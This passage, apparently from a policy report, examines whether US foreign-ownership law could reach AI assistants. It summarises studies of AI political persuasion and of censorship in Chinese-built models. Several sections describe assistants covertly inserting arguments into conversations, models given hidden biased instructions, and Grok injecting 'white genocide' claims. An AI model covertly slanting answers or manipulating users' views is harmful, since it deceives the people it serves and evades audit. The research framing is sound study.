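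A public feed of images or videos is a much clearer case. OpenAI's Sora app, launched in 2025, was built around a feed where users scrolled through videos that other users had made with a model. A Chinese app of that design would satisfy both clauses about as well as TikTok does.

| What the act requires | Private chats only | Chats shared by link | Public feed of users' creations |
|---|---|---|---|
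| An account to generate, share and view content | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Over a million monthly users | Depends on the app | Depends on the app | Depends on the app |
| Users can distribute content that others see | No | Probably | Yes |
| Users can view content that others generated | No | Probably | Yes |

No court has had to settle this, because no President has designated an assistant. If one did, the company might escape the act by removing the share button, and the assistant would still give its remaining users the same answers. The act makes sense for platforms where the concern is what millions of people see from each other, but whether it covers an assistant depends on a sharing feature that has almost nothing to do with concerns about the assistant's answers.

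The text of the act limits its reach in two other ways. It prohibits hosting inside the United States but doesn't mention companies that only carry internet traffic, so Americans could presumably still open a chatbot's website hosted on servers in China. The general route also doesn't apply when an American company runs a Chinese open-weight model in its own app, because the operator is American.

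### What the Supreme Court decided

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that PAFACA violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. On 17 January 2025, two days before the prohibition was due to start, the Supreme Court ruled against them in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). No justice dissented. The Court had heard argument only a week earlier, and it said its analysis should be read narrowly.

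Much depended on how strictly the Court would review the law. The Congressional Research Service report *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) explains that courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law is the least restrictive way to advance a compelling interest. Content-neutral laws get intermediate scrutiny, so they need only serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

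The Court began by doubting whether the First Amendment applied. PAFACA regulates who controls a company, and the challengers could not point to a case in which the Court had treated such a rule as a direct regulation of expression. But an effective ban on a platform with 170 million American users burdens what those users can say and see. The Court therefore assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the Court should have decided the question, since earlier cases left "no doubt" that the First Amendment applied.

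The Court then found the law content-neutral, at least as it applied to TikTok. The prohibition depended on China's control, and TikTok could not have escaped it by showing different videos. The government's main justification, preventing China from collecting the personal data of American users, was also content-neutral, and the Court upheld the law on that basis. TikTok gathered users' locations, private messages and phone contacts, among other data, and Chinese law could require ByteDance to hand data over. The Court did not require the government to prove that this had happened, and gave "substantial respect" to its judgment that it might.

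The challengers proposed milder measures, including disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing. The Court held that these alternatives didn't matter under intermediate scrutiny, which doesn't require the government to choose the option that restricts speech least. It also rejected the complaint that other apps collected as much data, reasoning that Congress may deal with one part of a problem at a time.

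The government's second justification matters most for assistants. It feared that China could use its control of TikTok's recommendation algorithm to alter what Americans saw without their noticing. The challengers argued that this justification was based on content, so the whole law should face strict scrutiny. The Court did not decide the question, because it reasoned that Congress would have passed the act for data protection alone and the second justification could not change the outcome. It explained that the law's ban on cooperating on the algorithm served to protect data, because ByteDance used American data to train the algorithm in China.

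The appeals court in Washington had assumed that strict scrutiny applied, accepted preventing covert manipulation and data collection as compelling interests, and still upheld the act. The Supreme Court affirmed the result without adopting that part of the reasoning.

Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the outcome, approved of the Court's decision not to rely on the government's concern about covert content manipulation by TikTok. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. Publishers constantly decide which stories to tell without explaining why, and in his view Americans may make such choices together with a foreign adversary. He had "serious reservations" about calling the law content neutral. The concern about spying persuaded him to uphold it, though he did not know whether it would work, since an adversary might just replace one lost app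 with another.

Wang and Lee argue in *The Exception That Persists* that the Court deferred too much to the government. Judges had previously deferred to security predictions about physical equipment, such as Huawei's telecommunications gear. On a platform like TikTok, they say, nobody can neatly separate sensitive data from protected speech, so deferring to the government on data gives it a "blank check" over a forum for public discussion. They seem right about the ruling's effect. The justices could reply that the law before them addressed a real data problem, and that they explicitly said any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry".

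### Which parts carry over to an assistant

The data argument carries over best, at least for an app that sends conversations to servers in China. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If Biden Knocked Tiktok, Can Trump Deep-Six DeepSeek?*, a legal blog post from early 2025, argues that it is even stronger for such an assistant than for TikTok, because people tell assistants about their legal problems and their employers' secrets, which raises the risk of blackmail. The post also argues that people who use an assistant have less at stake under the First Amendment than people who make videos. That claim is weaker, because the Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive foreign political material, and asking an assistant questions is a way of receiving it.

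Some of the facts that helped the government apply less to assistants. No Chinese assistant has had anything like TikTok's 170 million American users. Gorsuch rejected warning users as a remedy partly because TikTok could copy the contact lists on their phones, and a warning does not protect the people on those lists. A conversation with an assistant consists mostly of what the user chose to type. It may well mention other people, but a warning would be more likely to work.

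The data argument is much weaker when an American company runs the model on its own computers. The remaining concern is what the model says, and the Supreme Court declined to rely on that justification. The ruling therefore supports restrictions on assistants whose developers hold the data more strongly than restrictions on open-weight models that American companies have built into their own products.

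The company behind a designated assistant could also raise an argument that the Court set aside. TikTok had objected that the exception for review sites made the act depend on subject matter. The Court did not rule on this because the exception belongs to the general route, and Congress had named TikTok directly. An assistant could be covered only through the general route. But the company's challenge would go to the same appeals court in Washington, where judges have already treated countering covert manipulation as a compelling interest.

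The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling to mean that a law can still count as neutral when some legislators defend it on grounds of content, provided that its text is neutral and it also has a neutral purpose. Legislators who worry about slanted answers therefore have an incentive to write a law about data, though such a law might not make the answers any less slanted.

Other countries could use the data argument against American assistants. Wang and Lee note that the EU's highest court struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance laws. The European Commission approved a third in 2023, after the United States had set up a court to review complaints from Europeans. China has no such arrangement, and in 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in a case about staff in China having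 access to European users' data. European regulators evidently trust American safeguards more than Chinese ones, but they apply the same test to both countries.

### The TikTok joint venture

TikTok stopped working for American users on the evening of 18 January 2025 and began to return the next day. On 20 January President Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the act for 75 days, without invoking the extension that the act provides. He postponed enforcement further in later orders. In September 2025 he signed an order declaring a planned sale a qualified divestiture, and in January 2026 a new joint venture with majority-American ownership took over TikTok's American operations.

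ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the act's 20% threshold. The American companies Oracle and Silver Lake took 15% each, as did MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. ByteDance and MGX together bring foreign ownership to at least 34.9%. A broadcaster's parent company with the same shareholders would have needed the FCC's approval, but the Abu Dhabi stake does not matter under PAFACA.

ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new owners' joint venture, which is to retrain it on American users' data. User data stays on American cloud infrastructure and the algorithm is subject to security monitoring, according to the AI auditing firm BABL AI's *U.S. President Signs TikTok Divestment Bill into Law*.

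A licence is hard to reconcile with a rule against "any cooperation" on a recommendation algorithm. The best defence is that ByteDance handed over a copy and has no further part in running it. That defence weakens if the joint venture needs ByteDance's engineers or later versions of the algorithm. But the act lets the President determine whether the deal complies, and he determined that it does.

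How much the sale reduces Chinese influence on content depends on how that influence was supposed to work. If the fear was that Chinese officials would tell ByteDance to demote a topic, the sale helps a great deal, because ByteDance no longer operates the American feed. A bias already in the algorithm's design is harder to deal with. Retraining may remove it, but checking this would mean comparing the system's recommendations before and after. Wang and Lee cite a study that found an unusually high ratio of content favourable to the Chinese Communist Party on TikTok, even though users engaged more with critical content. Repeating that study on the new feed would provide better evidence of bias than the list of shareholders.

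The sale also gave new people the power to shape the feed. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, belongs to the family that controls CBS, and PAFACA does not prevent an American owner from making TikTok favour his politics. The act was written to deal with foreign adversaries, so this is not a failure by its own standard. But users who want a feed free of any owner's influence have gained less than they might expect from a divestiture.

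The problem would be greater with an assistant, because the model produces the answers themselves. Suppose an American company bought Kimi's American business. It would get the app, the accounts and the right to write the assistant's instructions. If it kept Moonshot's model, it would also keep whatever the model had learned in training. With open weights, it could run the model without any continuing relationship with Moonshot that the President could forbid. Switching to an American model would remove the influence, but the company would lose most of what made the product Kimi.

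## How far an AI assistant resembles a broadcaster

Congress wrote section 310 for broadcasting stations and PAFACA for social feeds. An assistant shares some features with each, and the second premise of the argument for an ownership rule depends on which ones.

The table below compares the three. Its audience figures come from the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports the figures for television and social media, and *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports the figure for assistants.

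| Feature | Television station | Social feed | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce channel | Yes | No | No |
| Public licence (United States) | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Message | One programme for everyone | Other people's posts, in a different order for each user | A new answer for each user |
| Owner's control | Editors choose each item | Rules for ranking and removing posts | Training, standing instructions, search sources and filters |
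| Share of people using it for news | 52% | 54% | 10% |
| Concentration | A few national networks, many local stations | A few large platforms | A few leading developers |
| What outsiders can see | Everything broadcast | Most posts, but not each user's feed | Only answers to their own questions |
| Switching | Change the channel | Easy, but contacts stay behind | Easy in an app, often impossible inside another company's product |

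### Licences, scarcity and concentration

The comparison with broadcasting is weakest on scarcity. Assistants don't compete for frequencies, so no government has to choose who may offer one. American developers also don't receive a licence, so the state can't ask for something in return for one. Assistants with open weights resemble broadcasters even less, because anyone with enough hardware can run another copy of the model.

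A defender of ownership limits could instead point to concentration, since few companies can afford to train a leading model. In *The Right to Access Foreign Communicative Infrastructure*, Arun (2026) agrees that private concentration can narrow public debate, but recommends remedies such as antitrust law. Arun warns that making foreign apps easy to restrict would leave a few American companies in charge.

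That warning fits the American market, where Moonshot is a challenger, but it fits Brazil less well, because a rule there would fall mostly on the market leaders. Even in Brazil, market concentration would be an equally good reason to regulate a dominant Brazilian company.

Users can also leave an assistant fairly easily. Unlike people who quit a social network, they don't lose contact with anyone. The main loss is whatever the old assistant remembered. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, addressed this when recruiting people to a new assistant by asking each person's old assistant to write a handover document about the user's preferences. An Airbnb customer can't switch the company's service agent for another, and may not know which model is answering.

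### Control over the answers

A television editor can watch an item before it airs, but the owner of a social feed sets priorities and filters without knowing exactly what they will produce. Arun calls this "algorithmic content mediation" to distinguish it from editing. For example, when Elon Musk began changing Twitter's algorithms, the platform started promoting a menswear writer to users everywhere, for reasons that remain unclear.

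An assistant's developer has more control than that, because its own model writes the answers, but it still doesn't see them in advance. The developer can get a model to refuse a topic fairly reliably, but getting it to promote an opinion discreetly is harder. Velez and colleagues found this when they told their assistant to work arguments about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, into conversations where the subject fitted. The assistant argued for the policy more often than against it, and when it argued against, it often began by conceding the policy's benefits. The researchers also used a second model to catch insertions that looked forced.

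A developer has less precise control over what its assistant says than a broadcaster has over its programmes, but it can slant millions of different answers with one change. A broadcaster has to produce each slanted programme. In May 2025, for example, xAI's assistant Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. If the change is in the model itself, it also affects other companies' products that use the model. Giving every user a different answer therefore doesn't make an assistant less of a mass medium.

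### Private answers

Ofcom and the EU's General Court could examine what CGTN and RT had broadcast, because every viewer received the same programmes. Nobody outside the company can examine what an assistant has told all its users. A user who gets an answer about Taiwan has little reason to wonder what other people were told. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbots, also raises the concern that people don't realise that a tool they regard as neutral is influencing them.

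People also seem to be poor judges of whether a model's claims are accurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people chat with human or AI persuaders and then asked whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

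Outsiders can still question an assistant and record its answers. Velez and colleagues argue that independent audits could detect covert persuasion in this way, because any slant has to appear in the answers. Audits work best on open-weight models, since a downloaded copy stays the same until someone alters it. A company can change its own assistant overnight, and the answers may vary with the user's language, location and past conversations. Auditors can therefore establish how an assistant tends to answer certain questions, but they can't reconstruct what it told the public in the week before an election.

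The strongest reason to worry more about an assistant than about a television station is that an assistant's slant is harder to see. But a domestic owner's slant would be just as hard to see as a foreign owner's, so this is a reason to give auditors access whoever owns the company.

### How many people ask assistants for news

The share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute. Only 1% call them their main source of news. Use is highest among people who already follow the news closely and among the young, at 17% of the youngest group compared with 5% of the oldest.

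Use of AI assistants for news grew mainly in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and in southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reported that it isn't rising in the United States or Britain. The audience is therefore growing fastest where the popular assistant is often foreign, and slowest in the United States, which supplies most of the law on foreign ownership.

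Assistants also do things that a news bulletin can't. Of those who use them for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, and a third ask whether a news source is reliable. A slanted assistant could therefore affect what people think of other media too. In the 27 markets where the survey asked about following links, 9% of people used assistants for news, and fewer than half of those users (4% of all people) said they always or often clicked through to the source. People may also overstate how often they check.

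An assistant's answers about history or economics can shape someone's politics, as can its answers about the news. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.5% concerned elections or voting.

### Conversations designed to persuade

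*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers, from Britain's AI Security Institute and several universities, had told the model which side to argue.

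Across the conditions the researchers tested, the average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. Conversations persuaded people more than a 200-word written message did, and over a third of one model's effect remained a month later.

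Models were most persuasive when they produced many factual claims, but this made them less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one by adding a second model that chose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. A government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading developer's help.

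Talking to an AI model can also shift voters' views of candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which a model argued for one of the two leading candidates. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The conversations had larger effects than traditional video adverts usually do. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that about a third of the shift lasted for weeks, and that the model was less than half as persuasive when it had to argue without facts.

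In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to messages of human length at human typing speed. Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the effect of talking to a model had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

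These experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation has started. The researchers chose the subject, paid people to discuss it and told the model to persuade them. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants also knew that the model would try to do this, according to Nature Asia (2025). In ordinary use, people choose their own subjects and can stop after one reply.

### Answers to ordinary questions

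A slanted assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants asked a model about political topics before giving their opinions. Some models had hidden instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" (PsyPost, *Just a few chats with a biased AI*). Most participants used the model like a search engine, and about 81% of opening questions took the form "What is…?". Their opinions still moved towards the model's bias. For instance, Republicans who used the liberal model ended up less supportive of a conservative position than Republicans who used a neutral one.

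The researchers chose obscure topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, so few participants had firm views. People might be harder to persuade on abortion or immigration. But many Americans know little about Xinjiang or the history of Taiwan, and a foreign government may care more about such subjects than about American domestic disputes.

A chatbot can also influence opinion without hidden instructions. A Yale study found that ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events can shift readers' social and political opinions (Yale University, *AI's hidden bias*, 2026). This happened even when the questions were neutral and the answers accurate (Dolan, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, 2026), though the shifts were subtle. The study still makes it harder to treat slant as a specifically foreign problem, since any developer's model has to emphasise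 some facts over others.

Velez and colleagues provide the best evidence on ordinary use over time. Their 3,160 participants, registered voters from three American states, used the new assistant for four weeks before the experiment began. Over the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's existing view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

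Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question as an imaginary ballot measure, on which covert persuasion shifted support by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The one-point figure is uncertain because the data are compatible with anything from a small shift in the opposite direction to a gain of 3.7 points.

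The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. Those who encountered the arguments changed their views only a little more than the group as a whole, probably because a few sentences in a conversation about something else are easy to ignore. The covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it.

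This is reassuring about an assistant that keeps bringing up its owner's opinions. It is less informative about one that answers badly when asked about a sensitive subject, which is closer to what people fear from a censored model. In a more relevant test from the same study, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that gave either a positive or a balanced account of it. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

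That effect is several times larger than the covert one, but it depended on paying people to raise the subject. When they chose their own topics, people seldom discussed even prominent issues. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. If questions about Taiwan are as rare, slanted answers will reach few people in a normal month. They could reach many more during a crisis, when people who had never thought about Taiwan start asking about it.

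The experiment may also understate what a determined developer could do, because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, while a developer could train the model itself to be more persuasive. The researchers also point out that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

### What is missing on foreign states

No published field study appears to have tested whether a foreign government has shifted public opinion through an assistant. Waight, Yang and colleagues show in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that state-controlled media affect models' output, but they don't measure whether readers change their minds. There is more evidence on television. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of TikTok, cites research in 19 countries which found that watching CGTN changed attitudes towards China.

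The nearest experiment on assistants tested whether a chatbot's supposed nationality affects how well it persuades. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate either government surveillance or social media with a chatbot. Half of them believed that it was American and half that it was Chinese, though everyone was talking to GPT-4o. On average, participants moved about ten points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side. Its supposed nationality made no detectable difference to that shift, even though participants had less faith in the supposedly Chinese model's intentions before the conversation.

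Neither topic was about China, so people might be more suspicious of a Chinese assistant that defended Beijing's position on Taiwan. A more specific warning may also reduce an assistant's influence more than telling people its nationality. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue for the views of most economists and found that it persuaded people less when they had been warned that it was politically biased.

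Researchers could test the fear directly by combining these designs. They could give some people an assistant that answers questions about China as a censored model does, give others an uncensored version, and compare the two groups' opinions after several months of use. They could also measure more than stated opinion, as *Foreign influencer operations* did by asking participants to sign a petition commemorating Tiananmen. Until someone runs such a test, a government that restricts foreign assistants to protect public opinion will be inferring the danger from short experiments, most of which used models instructed to persuade.

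## What models say under their home state's rules

The persuasion experiments tested whether a slanted assistant can change people's opinions. It is easier to test whether assistants from a given country are slanted. Most studies of slant concern China, whose law sets political requirements for chatbots and whose models people use abroad.

### The Interim Measures

In summer 2023 the Chinese government issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. Pan and Xu (2026) set out the main provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion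 properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before launching to the public. Violations bring penalties under China's existing laws on cybersecurity and data.

A ban on harming the nation's image has no obvious boundary, but technical standards partly define what an assessor will accept, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. A provider submits 2,000 test questions, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions in the set. Providers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. CEIAS thinks the companies probably write the harmless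 questions themselves, which would let them choose ones unrelated to politics. Refusing a borderline political question would then be much safer for a developer than answering it.

The regulator enforces the rules. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing, and the total had reached 611 by November 2025, according to CEIAS. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised CAC teams audited how models answered politically sensitive questions. Enforcement affects both the text models learn from and the filters around them. During a 2025 campaign, the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources", in the regulator's words, and other companies improved the software that blocks political and pornographic material.

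The Measures govern services offered to the public in China, so they don't require Moonshot to give Canadians the same answers. But a developer that releases one set of weights worldwide also exports whatever training it did to satisfy the regulator.

### 145 questions about China

Pan and Xu ran the most thorough comparison of refusals. They wrote 145 questions, nearly all of the form "Please tell me about…". They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put the questions to nine models, in 100 separate conversations with each (fewer for one). Four were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek), and the other five were versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama 2.

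BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The non-Chinese models refused between 0 and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning they failed to convey the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, fell within the non-Chinese range, so this measure separates Chinese from non-Chinese models less clearly.

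Such gaps might have innocent explanations, such as Chinese developers having weaker technology, different customers or different training text. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that the government lets people discuss or publicises itself, such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on these questions, although a model that was simply bad at Chinese politics should have done poorly on them too.

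They also compared answers in Chinese and English. If censored Chinese-language text were the cause, asking in English should have removed much of the gap. Models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the language mattered much less than where the model came from. The training text may still play a role, since a model can carry what it learned in one language into another.

Pan and Xu say their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the Measures, refused least, which fits the regulatory explanation, but its academic origins might also explain the result. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth, from DeepSeek, dates from early 2025, so 60% and 36% are not reliable estimates of how often current Chinese assistants refuse.

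*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, fills some of these gaps. It tested four recent Chinese-built models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, and four American ones on requests written as if by citizens seeking help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Only the names of the cities and the word for the government differed between versions of a request. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused.

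| Where the activity takes place | Chinese-built models | US-built models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. Because each model is compared with itself, neither a general tendency to refuse nor weak technology can explain the difference.

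The refusals also fit a pattern from earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. In the new experiment, Chinese-built models refused 24% of requests to express support for the government and 54% of requests to organise people in support of it. Training a model merely to flatter the government would not explain why it refuses to help the government's supporters organise.

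The results are less clear for politics in general. In a separate test of harmful requests, such as help with manipulating an election, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that Chinese-built models were especially likely to refuse political ones. Individual models also differ a lot. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests how models handle requests that could serve propaganda campaigns, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign political requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance fell by 55 percentage points. The drop was under 10 points for ten of the nineteen models tested.

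### Four ways an answer can go wrong

Users can at least see when a model refuses, though they may not see why. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. Their best guess is that a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong triggered the refusal.

Omissions can be hard to notice. One Chinese model, asked about internet censorship, answered that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for omissions systematically by comparing DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it writes out beforehand. They asked it in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. The service blocked only 12 topics outright (1.9%),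 but 11.1% of the remaining answers contained none of the topic's keywords, even though the reasoning had used them. This never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the 9/11 attacks.

Counting keywords is crude because a good answer can paraphrase, but the study is still a useful warning about refusal rates. DeepSeek's refusal rates of 1.9% here and 36% in Pan and Xu's study are not directly comparable. The questions differed, and Qiu and colleagues counted only error messages and blank replies as refusals, while Pan and Xu also counted polite apologies.

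The third form is a false statement. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. It is hard to tell whether this was censorship or an ordinary error, because models often generate false details about people who appear rarely in their training data. Censorship may be why the data contained so little about Liu.

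Audit results also depend on what the auditor counts as false. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, reported that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information in response to 60% of prompts about false claims that Beijing promotes. The failures included saying that "Taiwan is a part of China", a disputed claim about sovereignty, which is a different kind of failure from inventing a career for Liu Xiaobo.

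Answers about Taiwan also include the clearest examples of official phrasing. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions in Chinese and English, such as "Is Taiwan a country?" Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed all ten in both languages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both. Qwen's answers included the Chinese government's formula that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China".

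Ko, who did most of the benchmark's scoring, sits in Taiwan's legislature. An answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, so a carefully neutral answer could fail. A French model, Mistral Large 3, scored lower than China's MiniMax M2. Ko suggests that Chinese developers may deliberately tune their models' English answers as foreign propaganda, because DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. That four-question difference is just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance on Ko's test (p = 0.046), but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.125. Larger tests mostly find that Chinese-built models are more slanted in Chinese than in English.

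### From refusing to reframing

Newer models may refuse less often while slanting their answers more. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese, mostly on photographs of politically sensitive subjects. The study used two other AI models to classify whether each response advanced the Chinese government's account. Describing the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade would count, as would calling a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre.

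The study included four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Refused outright | Advanced the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Unlike a user who gets a refusal, a user who reads a fluent description of a training centre has no reason to look elsewhere. Counting only refusals would miss this difference and suggest that Qwen had become more open.

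Four generations of models are too few for a firm statistical conclusion about the trend. The models also differ in size and design, and all are small compared with the ones behind leading assistants. Human experts often disagreed about what counted as official framing. The AI judges missed more than half of the responses that the experts agreed were slanted, so the true rates may be higher.

The evidence for a difference between countries is weaker still. Chinese-built models used the official framing between 1.6 and 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on the judge, and the difference between models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. As one would expect, Chinese-built models advanced the official account more often on sensitive images (18.4% of trials) than on benign ones (3.5%). The language of the question mattered about as much as the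 model's origin and affected the non-Chinese models too, which suggests that the slant comes from the training text as well as developers' choices.

### The US government's tests

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

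That ratio doesn't measure how common such answers were. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English responses and 12% of its Chinese responses matched misleading party talking points.

CAISI then tested a Moonshot model with an expanded set of questions. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Because the questions changed, Kimi's 26% can't be compared with DeepSeek V3.1's 12%. An earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese on the expanded set.

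CAISI has a stake in the results. The Trump administration had instructed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary introduced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". But its findings point in the same direction as the academic ones. They also suggest that Americans who use these models in English get a fairly mild version of what Chinese speakers get, even on subjects where the party has an official position.

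### Filters and weights

A developer can control a model's political answers with a filter, which checks questions and answers and blocks some of them, or by training the model to answer differently. The filter runs on the developer's servers, so anyone who runs the weights elsewhere gets the trained answers without the filter.

Some filters are visible to users. DeepSeek's service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" to Qiu and colleagues, and Ernie Bot sometimes tells users to change the subject and then erases the conversation. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the filter's effect from the model's. They put the same questions to DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service and to a copy hosted by Amazon, then measured how much each set of answers differed from those of other developers' models. The answers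 from DeepSeek's service stood out on Chinese topics but not on American ones. The answers from Amazon's copy did not stand out on either, which suggests that much of the censorship came from DeepSeek's service rather than the model.

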